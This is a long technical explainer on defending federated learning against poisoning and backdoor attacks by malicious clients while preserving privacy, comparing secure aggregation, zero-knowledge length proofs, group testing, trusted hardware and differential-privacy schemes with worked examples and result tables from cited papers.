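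If C was only slow, however, its message of 3 may arrive after the server has rebuilt C's masks, and the server could then work out that C's update is 7. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each client adds a further, private mask to prevent this. The server rebuilds the private masks of clients that finished and the shared masks of clients that dropped out, but never both for the same client. Rebuilding the masks becomes a bottleneck in large federations. *Setup Once, Secure Always* notes that agreeing on new seeds in every round also takes much more work as clients join. The number of pairs rises from 4,950 with a hundred clients to 499,500 with a thousand.

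### When one client sends −100

If B replaces its update of 5 with −100, its message becomes −98 and the sum falls from 15 to −90. The server can detect that something is wrong, but an attack by any of the three clients could have produced the same messages.

| Attacker | Updates of A, B and C | Masks for A–B, A–C and B–C | Messages from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100, 3, 7 | 100, 5, −1 | 5, −98, 3 |
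| B | 3, −100, 7 | 4, −2, 6 | 5, −98, 3 |
| C | 3, 7, −100 | 1, 1, −104 | 5, −98, 3 |

If the masks are drawn from the full range, the messages fit all three explanations equally well. The server could discard the round, but it would lose the honest clients' work, and B could attack again. With a smaller change, even the sum might look normal.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct result. A malicious client can also corrupt the sum by using inconsistent masks.

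Robust aggregation rules can't solve this problem using the sum alone. A sum of 15 could come from 3, 5 and 7, whose median is 5, or from 0, 0 and 15, whose median is 0. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) describes privacy and security as contradictory aims, since privacy requires hiding information about individual clients and security requires comparing their contributions. Methods that attempt to achieve both aims reveal limited information about each update, or about small groups of updates, and hide the rest.

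### Proving that an update is short

In RoFL, each client proves that its update is within a set length:

1. The client sends a commitment to every parameter of its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the server can't read the number, and the client can't change it later.
2. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that each number lies within a permitted range without revealing it.
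3. To limit the length of the whole update, the client also commits to the square of each number and proves that the squares add up to less than the squared limit.
4. The server rejects clients whose proofs fail, checks that the masks are consistent, and decodes only the sum.

The range check is necessary even when the client proves a limit on the sum of squares, because the arithmetic wraps round. Suppose numbers wrap at 1,000 and the sum of squares may not exceed 100, so no parameter should exceed 10. A parameter of 32 has a square of 1,024, which wraps to 24 and falls within the limit.

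With a limit of 10 on each client, B can't produce a valid proof for −100. But because the proof limits only an update's length, not its direction, B can still send −10, which cuts the sum from 15 to 0.

Lycklama and colleagues suggest limiting the length of each update to 1.5 times the median in that round. Clients can report their lengths so that the server can find the median, which they consider a marginal loss of privacy. Otherwise, the server learns only the sum of the updates and that each one is within the limit. Updates stay private even if a malicious server colludes with some fraction of the clients, but the protection against bad updates assumes that the server follows the protocol.

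The proofs are slow to produce and large to upload. For a model with 262,000 parameters, a powerful machine took about 155 seconds to produce them and a weaker one about 500 seconds. Each client uploaded 51 to 75 MB, compared with about 1 MB for a plain update. Upload size grows in proportion to the model, so with 10 million parameters each client would upload almost 2 GB per round.

When the limit applies to each parameter separately, the server can save time by checking a random sample after the client has committed to its numbers. This cut the client's proof time from 154 seconds to 9 but did not reduce the upload. If 0.5% of parameters break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a 1 in 100 million chance of missing them all. An attacker that changes one parameter out of 262,000, as in the attack on Krum that Chang and colleagues describe, would go undetected almost 99% of the time with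 a sample of that size.

Lycklama and colleagues tested the limits against backdoors. A suitable limit stopped an attacker from planting a backdoor with one enlarged update. It also held back an attacker present in every round when the backdoor affected common inputs, such as ordinary 7s. But with one malicious client in every round, backdoors for rare inputs still worked half the time after 75 rounds on digits and 500 rounds on photographs. An attacker doesn't need to find naturally rare inputs, because an artificial trigger can turn common inputs into rare ones.

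The limit also fails when there are many attackers. Backdoors for common inputs worked more than half the time when attackers made up 27% of a round's clients in the digit test and 50% in the photograph test. Length proofs are therefore most useful in large federations, where an attacker can rarely take part repeatedly, although the upload is also hardest to manage there.

### Comparing updates without seeing them

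Krum and similar rules need only the distances between updates. Clients can calculate these distances from secret shares, pieces of a number that reveal it only when combined.

Suppose client A hides its update, 3, in the line 3 + 2x, and client B hides its update, 5, in the line 5 + 4x. Each client receives one point on each line.

| | Hidden value, x = 0 | A's share, x = 1 | B's share, x = 2 | C's share, x = 3 |
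|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's update | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| B's update | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Difference | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 |

Because the slopes are random and the numbers wrap round, nobody can learn anything about the hidden value from one share, but two shares are enough to work out the line. The clients send the server only their shares of the difference, and the server extends the line back to x = 0 to find −2. To protect the value from several colluding clients, the system uses a curve with more random terms. With spare shares, the server can correct some of the false shares that malicious clients send.

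*FORTA* (Shahul and Harshan, 2025) uses this method with a modified version of Krum. The server reconstructs the difference between every pair of updates, calculates the distances and selects the clients that look honest. It also counts how often each client's shares look false and gives worse scores to clients with higher counts. In tests with 30 clients, the system allowed for nine colluding to spy and ten sending bad updates. The modified rule was more accurate than ordinary Krum, but all the clients had similar data and the attackers used only noise or scaled updates. The paper gives no running times. Thirty clients form 435 pairs, so a model with a million parameters would need 435 million decodings per round.

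FORTA also has a serious privacy flaw. The server learns the full differences between updates, and it can combine these with the final sum to work out every update. In the example, B's update is 2 more than A's, C's is 4 more than A's, and the three add up to 15, so A's update must be (15 − 2 − 4)/3 = 3. The same calculation works for every parameter, apart from small rounding errors, so the scheme doesn't provide the privacy from a curious server that Shahul and Harshan intend.

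The scheme by Egger and Bitar avoids this by having clients square the differences before the server sees them. The clients also add random terms that vanish at x = 0, so the server recovers the squared distance of 4 but not whether the difference was +2 or −2. To cope with heterogeneous data, the scheme mixes each update with those of its nearest neighbours before applying Krum:

1. The clients share their updates among themselves and send the server shares of the squared distances.
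2. The server identifies each client's nearest neighbours.
3. The server retrieves the sum of each group of neighbours without telling the clients who is in it. The clients first add random numbers that they all know but the server does not, so each sum stays hidden.
4. The server returns the hidden sums as new shares, and the clients remove the random numbers.
5. The clients calculate distances between the sums in the same way, and the server uses Krum to select one.

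Mixing makes honest contributions less scattered and also keeps Krum from outputting a single client's update. Krum normally selects one update as its result, so even a perfectly private calculation would reveal that update at the end. With mixing, the result for 40 clients and ten attackers is a sum of 30 updates.

In a real model, the distances between updates don't reveal the updates' directions, but they could still show which hospitals have similar patients. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) write in *FedGT* that it is unclear whether such comparisons leak extra information in an earlier scheme.

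*PRoVeFL* (2026) reveals less because several servers compare encrypted values and obtain only the difference multiplied by a random number. This shows which value is larger but hides the values themselves. The servers must cooperate to decrypt the result. Lycklama and colleagues report, based on discussions with industry, that organisations have struggled to set up servers that won't collude.

The guarantee in Egger and Bitar's scheme requires n > 3b and n > 2(z + b), where n is the number of clients, b the number sending bad data and z the number colluding to spy. With 40 clients, ten of them sending bad data, z can be at most nine. The guarantee also assumes that no client colludes with the server, because a single client could expose the sums of neighbours' updates by giving the server the shared random numbers.

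The next table gives accuracy on handwritten digits with 40 clients, 10 attackers and very uneven data. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead of using only one.

| Attack | Krum | Krum with mixing | Multi-Krum | Multi-Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hidden shifts | 74.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| Updates pointing against the honest average | 23.5% | 52.2% | 45.5% | 60.0% |
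| Sign reversal | 45.5% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| Label flipping | 62.1% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 89.3% |

Mixing helped in every case, but two of the attacks still kept accuracy near 60% or below. Each figure averages the highest accuracy reached in each of five runs, so the final models may have been less accurate.

The data each client sends grows with the square of the number of clients, whereas in earlier schemes it grew in proportion to that number. With 40 clients, the difference is roughly a factor of 40. Egger and Bitar reduce the amount of data by having clients report how small random changes to the model affect its loss. Each client then sends 64 numbers per round instead of 7,840. Five numbers per round were enough to fine-tune a language model with 355 million parameters.

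*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues, 2026) combines existing robust rules with another form of sharing, which can handle almost any calculation. The results are approximate, and colluding participants can learn a limited amount about the data instead of nothing.

### Testing clients in groups

The server can also look for attackers by examining the summed updates of small, overlapping groups. Suppose nine clients form a three-by-three grid, and the server receives a sum for each row and each column. If only the middle row and the right-hand column produce a bad model, the client where they cross is the likely attacker. With two attackers in different rows and columns, two rows and two columns fail, and all four clients at the crossings look suspicious.

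FedGT applies this idea to 15 clients in eight groups of four. The server tests each group's combined model on 100 labelled examples, estimates which clients best explain the bad results and excludes them. It then goes back to secure aggregation among the remaining clients. The server runs the test once, in the first or fifth round, and the test uses about twice as much communication as a normal secure round.

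The groups must overlap in a way that doesn't let the server work out a single client's update. If one group contained A, B and C and another only A and B, the server could subtract one sum from the other to find C's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues' design prevents the server from isolating fewer than four clients. That is much weaker protection than hiding each client among 15, and a server that secretly controlled three members of a group could calculate the fourth member's update.

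The next table shows the results with five malicious clients out of 15. These clients labelled horses as deer in one test and melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, as moles in the other.

| Defence | Horses labelled as deer | Accuracy on photographs | Melanomas labelled as moles | Accuracy on skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| Geometric median | 25.2% | 79.7% | 38.5% | 61.7% |
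| FedGT, excluding as many clients as it estimates are malicious | 18.6% | 79.5% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| FedGT, excluding every client above a suspicion threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% | 17.7% | 54.9% |
| Excluding exactly the five attackers | 3.7% | 80.5% | 20.0% | 61.0% |

The geometric median is a central point that is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. The server can estimate it from repeated secure sums, but this takes three times the usual communication in every round and doesn't identify the attackers.

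The skin images came from different imaging systems, so honest clients had very different data. FedGT sometimes excluded honest clients whose data was unusual. This helps explain why the threshold version missed fewer melanomas than a server that knew which clients were attackers, but lowered overall accuracy by more than five points compared with no defence. Even without attackers, it reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 60.7% in a single run.

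Xhemrishi and colleagues tested only false labels, not altered updates. A backdoor would probably pass if its trigger did not appear among the server's 100 examples. A client could also behave honestly during the test and start poisoning afterwards, unless the server repeated the test, which would add overhead.

### Letting protected hardware inspect the updates

With trusted hardware, a program can examine complete updates while the operator sees only the result. The clients verify which program is running and send it encrypted updates. The program decrypts them inside the protected hardware, applies a robust rule and releases the combined update. Colluding clients don't help the operator open the hardware, but the operator can still subtract their updates from a released sum.

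Running the checks inside trusted hardware avoids resource-intensive proofs and allows more thorough checks, but security then depends entirely on the hardware, as in Google's newest system. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues mention robust rules designed for Intel SGX, a protected area of a processor, but do not report their overhead. Any poisoning that gets past the chosen rule elsewhere will also get past it inside the hardware. Releasing the result of ordinary Krum also reveals one client's whole update.

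### What sums reveal over many rounds

Secure aggregation can reveal individual contributions over time, even when the server follows the protocol and doesn't alter the model. Suppose three clients, A, B and C, each repeat their own update in every round, but only two take part each time. The server sees A + B = 8, B + C = 12 and A + C = 10. Adding the first and last sums and subtracting the middle one gives 2A = 6, so A's update is 3, B's is 5 and C's is 7.

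Real updates change from round to round, so the server can only estimate them. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, reduced the error by estimating a single score for each client instead of its whole update. To find out who holds a particular record, the server does the following:

1. It uses similar data of its own to simulate updates with and without the record.
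2. In each round, it trains a detector that turns an update into a score, which tends to differ depending on whether the record was present.
3. It applies the detector to the sum of the clients' updates. The scoring step is linear, so the result equals the sum of the scores that the individual updates would have received.
4. It combines the rounds, using its list of who took part in each, to estimate every client's score and decide which clients hold the record.

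The same method can find poisoners if the server trains the detector on honest and poisoned updates instead of updates with and without a record. The other steps stay the same.

In the tests, ten of 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds, and five of the 50 had the property the server was looking for. The method reached an F1 score of at least 0.69 in every test. Its best scores for finding a record's owners included 0.79 and 0.86. A score of 0.80 could mean the server named five clients and was right about four. Poisoners were easier to find, especially those that trained the model to increase its error, because their whole update was abnormal. A single record has less effect on an update, particularly when the client has many others.

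The conditions favoured the server because it had data similar to the clients', the clients' data were alike, and some tests gave each client only 25 or 50 records. The method became less accurate with 100 or 200 clients. Kerkouche and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and they acknowledge that poisoners could avoid detection by attacking irregularly.

Their conclusion that secure aggregation provides "very limited privacy guarantees in practice" is too broad. The method needs roughly twice as many rounds as there are clients, and any method of this kind needs at least as many rounds as clients. Google's Japanese keyboard run had 8.5 million contributors but only 3,000 rounds, so the server could not have separated their contributions this way. Five banks that join every round are also safe from this calculation, because every sum contains the same five clients. But if one bank misses a round,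 the change in the sum gives a rough estimate of its contribution.

To identify a poisoner, the server has to learn something about one client that it could not learn about the group as a whole. Kerkouche and colleagues present finding a record's owner as a privacy failure and finding a poisoner as a security benefit, but both use the same information from the sums. Even when FedGT wrongly excludes an honest hospital, the server may learn that the hospital's patients or equipment are unusual. Differential privacy could make it harder to find either a record's owner or a poisoner.

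## Filtering updates that carry privacy noise

The noise that differential privacy adds to protect data can also hide poisoned updates. How serious this is depends largely on who adds the noise.

A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set of possible results S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ is a small allowance, often 0.00001, for results that break the e^ε limit.

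The definition limits how well membership inference can work. An attacker decides whether a record is a member using only the results it sees, so the definition applies to the set S of results that lead it to say yes. The probability that the result falls in S is the attack's true-positive rate if the record was in the data and its false-positive rate if it was not. The true-positive rate therefore can't exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ.

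| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

Many published experiments use an ε of 8 or more. Their noise may still defeat particular attacks, but the formal guarantee promises very little.

### One record or one client

Record-level privacy is defined by comparing datasets that differ in a single record. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses client-level privacy, which is defined by comparing datasets that differ in everything one client holds. On a phone, record-level privacy might protect one message, while client-level privacy protects the owner's whole history.

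In a federation of banks, record-level privacy protects one payment. A customer with 50 payments gets weaker protection because the limits add up, so an ε of 0.1 per payment allows an ε of up to 5 for all 50. Client-level privacy would hide a whole bank's contribution, which is more than customers need and very hard to achieve with only five banks. A vendor's ε is hard to interpret unless the vendor also specifies whether it protects a payment, a customer or a bank.

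### Who adds the noise

In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update, so the privacy guarantee holds even if the server tries to infer the client's data from the update. In central differential privacy, a trusted server combines the original updates and then adds noise to the result.

Central noise can be much smaller than local noise. If each of n clients clips its update to length C, one client can shift the average by at most about C/n, so a trusted server needs noise proportional to C/n. A client that hides its own update needs noise proportional to C, and averaging n such updates reduces the noise only to C/√n. With 10,000 clients, local noise leaves the average 100 times as noisy as central noise would.

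A third option is distributed differential privacy, in which the participants use cryptography to jointly compute the result and add the noise before anyone sees it. It is roughly as accurate as central noise and needs no trusted server, but it takes a lot of computation.

### How noise hides a poisoner

In the earlier example with ten updates to one parameter, a hidden attack moved every rule's result ten times as far when the honest values were ten times as spread out. Local noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2 would create the same wider spread among the clients that originally agreed.

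The effect is larger in a real model because the noise covers every parameter. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, give the noise needed for record-level privacy when each client uses all its records in every round:

standard deviation per parameter = 2C × √(2T × ln(1/δ)) / (m × ε)

Here C is the maximum length of any record's gradient, T is the number of rounds and m is the number of records per client. With C = 1, 100 rounds, 1,000 records, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.096. Across a million parameters, the noise has a length of about 0.096 × √1,000,000 = 96, while the honest gradient it is added to has a length of at most 1.

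Two honest updates are then about 136 apart even if the clients have identical data. An attacker can skip the noise and send an update of length 96 in one harmful direction. This update is also about 136 from each honest one, so a distance-based rule such as Krum has no basis for rejecting it. In an average over 100 clients, it contributes a shift of length 0.96, about as long as the longest possible honest gradient.

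Filtering updates by direction can work better when attackers cooperate, although a lone attacker is still hard to find. Each honest client's noise points in its own random direction, so ten attackers pushing the same way make one direction stand out.

### What privacy and robustness cost together

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that any method that is both robust and locally private must have a worst-case error of at least roughly

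d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

The error is the expected gap between the final model's loss on the honest clients' data and the lowest achievable loss. In the formula, d is the number of parameters, n the number of clients, f the number of Byzantine clients, m the number of records per client and ε the record-level privacy limit. G measures heterogeneity, in that the average squared distance of honest clients' gradients from their mean is at most G². The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

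The next table uses 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, with 10,000 records each, a million parameters, ε = 1 and G = 1.

| Cost | Formula | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | d/(ε²nm²) | 0.0001 |
| Privacy and robustness together | (f/n)/(ε²m²) | 0.000000001 |
| Robustness alone, with heterogeneous data | (f/n)G² | 0.1 |

More records per client would shrink the two privacy-related losses but not the loss from heterogeneity. Heterogeneity causes the largest loss in this example, so a federation of dissimilar hospitals may gain more by reducing differences between clients than by relaxing privacy.

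The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The task is to estimate an average, with squared distance as the loss.
- There are at least three clients, and fewer than half are Byzantine.
- The server is honest-but-curious, and each honest client's exchange with it is (ε, δ)-private, with ε and δ between 0 and 1.
- ε is at most 1/(4√(2n × ln(m + 1))).
- For some γ between 0 and 1, nδ is at least 2^(−m^(1−γ)) and at most 1/(8m^(1+γ)).
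- G is at least 1, and the method guarantees an error no greater than (f + 1)/(100(n − f)).

With 100 clients holding 10,000 records each, the theorem limits ε to about 0.006, far below the values in the experiments described here. But the separate proof of the joint error allows any ε below 1. Allouah and colleagues also designed a method whose error matches the formula up to a logarithmic factor, for smooth, bowl-shaped losses and much larger values of ε. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide outside the theorem's range, though it is not a proven minimum there.

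Combining privacy with robustness adds extra error because the server can't tell which clients are honest. The proof uses one client with real records, f clients whose records all equal −1, and others whose records all equal +1. A robust answer has to be accurate for every group of n − f clients that might be the honest ones, so it must reflect the first client's data fairly closely. Privacy limits how accurately anyone can learn those data, and therefore how accurate the answer can be.

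Under the best rule, the ratio of the joint error to the error from privacy alone is f/d, where f is the number of attackers and d is the number of parameters. With 10 attackers and a million parameters, the ratio is 1/100,000, so the joint error is negligible. For the coordinate-wise median, the joint error is d times larger in the best available analysis, so the ratio becomes f, or 10 in this example. Attackers can hide a small shift in every parameter, and a million small shifts add up. The analysis gives only an upper limit on the median's error, so the median may do better in practice.

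The better result uses a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). It checks every group of n − f clients, finds the one whose updates vary least along their most variable direction, and averages those updates. With 100 clients and 10 possible attackers, there are about 17 trillion groups to check, so SMEA is practical only for very small federations.

The matching method also relies on a limit on gradient length. Many researchers assume such a limit in their analyses so that they can ignore the distortion from clipping, which can be severe. If three clients have gradients of 9, −2 and −2 for a parameter, the average is about 1.7. Clipping each to a length of 1 gives 1, −1 and −1, which average about −0.33, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

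*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, March 2026) removes this assumption. Its method, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, combines robust aggregation with a redesigned clipping step and two stages of momentum, a running average that smooths out noise. The paper proves that, with high probability, the method's error stays within a limit, even for losses that are not bowl-shaped. The experiments used only handwritten digits, so the main advance is in the theory.

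Islamov and colleagues also found that the published error rate of an earlier method, DP-BREM, contradicts a known lower bound. The DP-BREM analysis assumed that clients' momentum values all follow the same distribution, which is unrealistic when the clients' data differ. An assessor should therefore check what each guarantee assumes about client data before comparing error rates.

### Why a trusted server changes the result

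Filtering conflicts with privacy noise when the server is curious, because clients have to add the noise before sending their updates, and the server can filter only what it receives. A trusted server can filter the original updates and add noise afterwards, so the noise doesn't hide malicious updates from the filter.

Earlier work cited in the trilemma paper shows that privacy and robustness can even help each other in that case. A robust result usually changes little when one client's update changes, so the server may need less noise to hide that client. Client-level privacy also limits the influence of a small group of attackers. Leaving δ aside, k clients can together change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(kε). For ten attackers, this limit is about 2.7 when ε = 0.1, but about 10 trillion when ε = 3, which is too large to give any protection.

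This protection depends on the server clipping the updates and adding the noise. If clients do this themselves, a malicious client can skip both steps. The clipping and noise that protect honest clients' privacy then don't limit what the malicious client sends.

### When more noise starts to help

The trilemma bound concerns how well a model fits the training data. Boudou and colleagues instead studied generalisation error, the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. In July 2026 they showed that, under attack, local noise first increases this gap and then reduces it.

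Their explanation involves an attack in two stages. The Byzantine clients first behave harmlessly while they observe honest updates and try to infer whether one particular record is in the training data. They then send harmful updates that depend on the answer, which makes the final model unusually sensitive to that record. The expected harm depends on two quantities:

harm = chance of inferring membership correctly × damage after a correct inference

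When there is little noise, the inference often succeeds, and adding more mainly makes the attackers harder to detect, so the damage grows. With a lot of noise, the inference fails and the gap shrinks towards zero. This change happens roughly when the noise per parameter reaches C√T/m, although the exact point depends on constants that the theory does not specify.

Experiments using the SMEA rule with seven clients, one of them Byzantine in most tests, followed this pattern. The results were close to the predictions for simple models on synthetic data and handwritten digits, and similar but harder to interpret for a neural network on small photographs. Individual runs varied a lot, so the pattern shows up in averages but might be hard to see in a single run.

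A small generalisation gap doesn't make a model useful. If noise reduces a ten-class model to random guessing, the model is right about 10% of the time on both training data and new data, so the gap is zero. The noise still makes the model fit its training data worse, as the trilemma bound describes. Boudou and colleagues also observe that practical privacy settings usually fall in the range where more noise makes generalisation worse. An operator therefore shouldn't add noise in the hope of passing the point where more noise starts to improve generalisation.

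### Noise that clients share

Local noise can do less harm to accuracy if much of it cancels. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) proposes a method for this called CafCor. Each pair of clients generates shared noise from a secret seed, and this noise cancels in the sum like the masks in secure aggregation. Each client may also add a little noise of its own.

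Unlike those masks, CafCor's noise is limited, so the server can still compare the updates and filter them. Each update carries about as much noise as under ordinary local privacy, so the limit alone doesn't make attackers easier to find. The benefit is that most of the honest clients' shared noise cancels out in the average.

The server filters the updates with a rule called CAF. It repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and gives less weight to those furthest out along it. It then returns the weighted average from the step at which the greatest variation was smallest. CAF takes at most 2f steps, so it avoids the trillions of groups that SMEA has to check.

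The next table compares the privacy-related error with that of a trusted server, for 100 clients and client-level privacy. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of heterogeneity. The figures for the trusted server and independent noise apply when nobody is malicious.

| Method | Error | Relative error, 5 attackers | Relative error, 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server adds the noise | d/(n²ε²) | 1 | 1 |
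| CafCor | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 6 | 11 |
| Each client adds independent noise | d/(nε²) | 100 | 100 |
| CafCor with the trimmed mean instead of CAF | fd/(nε²) | 500 | 1,000 |

CafCor's error grows with the number of attackers partly because noise shared with a malicious client may not cancel. Malicious clients can reveal their seeds to the server, but the guarantee allows for this. The comparison also shows that shared noise needs a suitable filter, since in this analysis the trimmed mean loses all the benefit of sharing noise.

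In tests with 100 clients, five of which attacked using the small hidden shifts of Baruch and colleagues, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing. Ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers was equally accurate. With independent local noise, accuracy was about 30% or less, even without attackers. When the malicious clients gave their seeds to the server, CafCor's accuracy fell by 8% on digits and by almost nothing on clothing.

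These results are encouraging about accuracy but provide little evidence about strong privacy. The client-level ε was between 26 and 40, and even an ε of 26.4 allows a probability to change by a factor of about 290 billion. The honest clients also had similar data, which makes filtering easier.

A separate test compared CAF with other rules on more varied data, with a trusted server and a record-level ε of 13.7. When five of 15 clients flipped labels on the digit task, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, while the best of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median reached just over 50%. The choice of rule can therefore matter a great deal even when the server is trusted.

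### Privacy noise against backdoors and inference

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) tested whether privacy noise could also stop backdoors. In one experiment, 2,400 clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, and one of the 24 clients in each round was malicious. The backdoor made the model read any image with an altered corner pixel as a 0.

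| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on the main task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping to length 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Clipping to length 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Clipping to length 5, plus a little noise | 16% | About 90% |
| Local privacy, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local privacy, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that differential privacy defends better than clipping. Clipping updates to length 3 stopped the backdoor almost as well as central differential privacy with ε = 3, and it kept accuracy 12 points higher. Clipping is also part of differential privacy, so it may account for much of the protection. An operator who needs only a defence against backdoors should try a tighter clipping limit before adding noise.

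The local privacy results in the table also depend on malicious clients adding noise as instructed. When only honest clients added noise, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. The server can't easily tell whether a client has added the right noise.

Privacy noise can also interfere with filters built to detect backdoors. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Multi-Krum and five other such filters on handwritten digits, with thirty clients in each round, six of them malicious. Of the other five, DeepSight compares the behaviour of clients' models, Flame and MESAS group updates by statistical similarity, FreqFed groups them by their frequency components, and FLShield has clients test one another's models.

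The table shows results at ε = 5, the paper's default for this dataset. "Kept" gives the share of malicious updates that passed the filter, followed by the share of honest updates that did.

| Filter | Backdoor success when attackers add noise | Kept | Backdoor success when attackers skip noise | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | All | 100% | All |
| DeepSight | 96% | 100%, 100% | 11% | 4%, 100% |
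| Flame | 69% | 37%, 59% | 11% | 2%, 70% |
| MESAS | 80% | 88%, 78% | 100% | 89%, 95% |
| FLShield | 82% | 37%, 40% | 92% | 45%, 44% |
| Multi-Krum | 77% | 36%, 57% | 100% | 98%, 42% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 7%, 69% | 100% | 98%, 42% |

DeepSight removed almost every malicious update without noise but none of those with noise, so attackers evaded it by adding the noise that the privacy rules require. FreqFed and Multi-Krum instead failed against attackers who left out the noise. Both filters kept nearly all of these attackers' updates and discarded most of the honest ones, probably because updates without noise are closer together and look more typical. An operator therefore needs to test a filter against attackers who add noise and attackers who don't.

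Noise alone was a weak defence when there were many attackers. When attackers added noise and the server used no filter, the backdoor succeeded 41% of the time with two malicious clients per round, 82% with four and 97% with six. Li and colleagues then designed a coordinated attack whose updates resemble honest updates with privacy noise. It succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six filters. All the countermeasures they tried reduced accuracy or privacy.

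Noise worked better against membership inference. Naseri and colleagues recreated the four-participant federation in which Nasr and colleagues had tested these attacks. On small photographs, local noise with ε = 8.6 cut the accuracy of an active attack by the server from 91% to 53%, close to guessing, but it also lowered the shared model's accuracy from 82% to 68%. Central noise with ε = 5.8 cut the accuracy of an active attack by a client from 75% to 52%. These figures are averages, so they don't show that people with unusual records were safe.

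Neither record-level nor client-level noise gave useful protection against property inference in a federation of ten clients. The clients trained a model to recognise gender, and an attacker tried to infer the race of people in another client's photographs. Record-level noise failed, as Melis and colleagues had expected. Client-level noise should help in principle, but with ε = 4.7 the model was only 57% accurate at its main task. With ε = 8.1 its accuracy reached 83%, but the attack's score fell only from 87% to 85%.

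### Noise before or after the robust rule

*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) tested privacy noise and the trimmed mean separately and together. Five of 20 simulated institutions reversed and doubled their updates. The F1 score is for the rarer of two classes, which represents cases such as fraud.

| Defence | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
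| None | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Local noise | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Local noise and trimmed mean | 0.651 | 0.119 |
| No attack and no defence | 0.841 | 0.722 |

Adding noise to the trimmed mean removed most of its benefit. About 70% of the records belonged to the common class, so a model that always predicted that class would be about 70% accurate. Only the trimmed mean without noise exceeded this accuracy under attack.

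The experiment used 12,000 synthetic records, so its exact figures may not apply to real banks or hospitals. Its noise was also very low, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 times the clipping limit. Nayak's approximate formula for the privacy guarantee is

ε ≈ (q/σ) × √(2T × ln(1/δ))

where q is the chance that a client takes part in a round, σ is the noise as a multiple of the clipping limit and T is the number of rounds. Nayak sets q to 1/20, which gives an ε of about 9. But all 20 clients took part in every round, so q should be 1, which gives about 186. Even that is too low, because the formula omits a term that dominates when ε is large. The standard conversion that Touat and colleagues use gives about 940. The noise therefore ruined the robust rule's performance while providing essentially no formal privacy.

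Touat and colleagues provide stronger evidence on where to add the noise. They simulated 11,850 clients, 24% of them Byzantine, with heterogeneous handwriting data. At the same client-level ε, they compared having clients add noise before a robust rule with having a joint computation add it inside the rule. They tested both under four attacks and at three privacy levels.

The second arrangement, called Giskard, finds the median of each parameter by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. At each step, it counts the clients whose value is at or below the midpoint, adds noise to the count, and uses the result to decide which half contains the median. Each client can change a count by only one, so the noise needed to hide a single client is small compared with a count of thousands.

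Giskard was the most accurate in 11 of the 12 tests. When attackers reversed their updates, its accuracy stayed near 91% at every privacy level. At ε = 100, under an attack designed to turn the average against the honest direction, it reached 63.1%, while local noise reached 16.0% with CAF and 10% with the median.

CAF is otherwise the stronger rule. In a test without noise, with 100 clients whose digit data were very uneven, the same type of attack reduced Giskard's median to 18% accuracy, while CAF reached 97%. Local noise can therefore cancel the advantage of a better rule. The comparison in the larger federation is good evidence for adding noise after filtering, but an ε of 100 gives no meaningful privacy, so the results at ε = 10 are more relevant to a real deployment.

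Touat and colleagues simulated the effect of the noise without running the encrypted computation for all 11,850 clients. Giskard divides that computation among small committees of participants, so it needs no trusted server. However, with 1,000 participants, 10% of them Byzantine, the busiest participant would have to send and receive about 392 GB to find the median of a single parameter.

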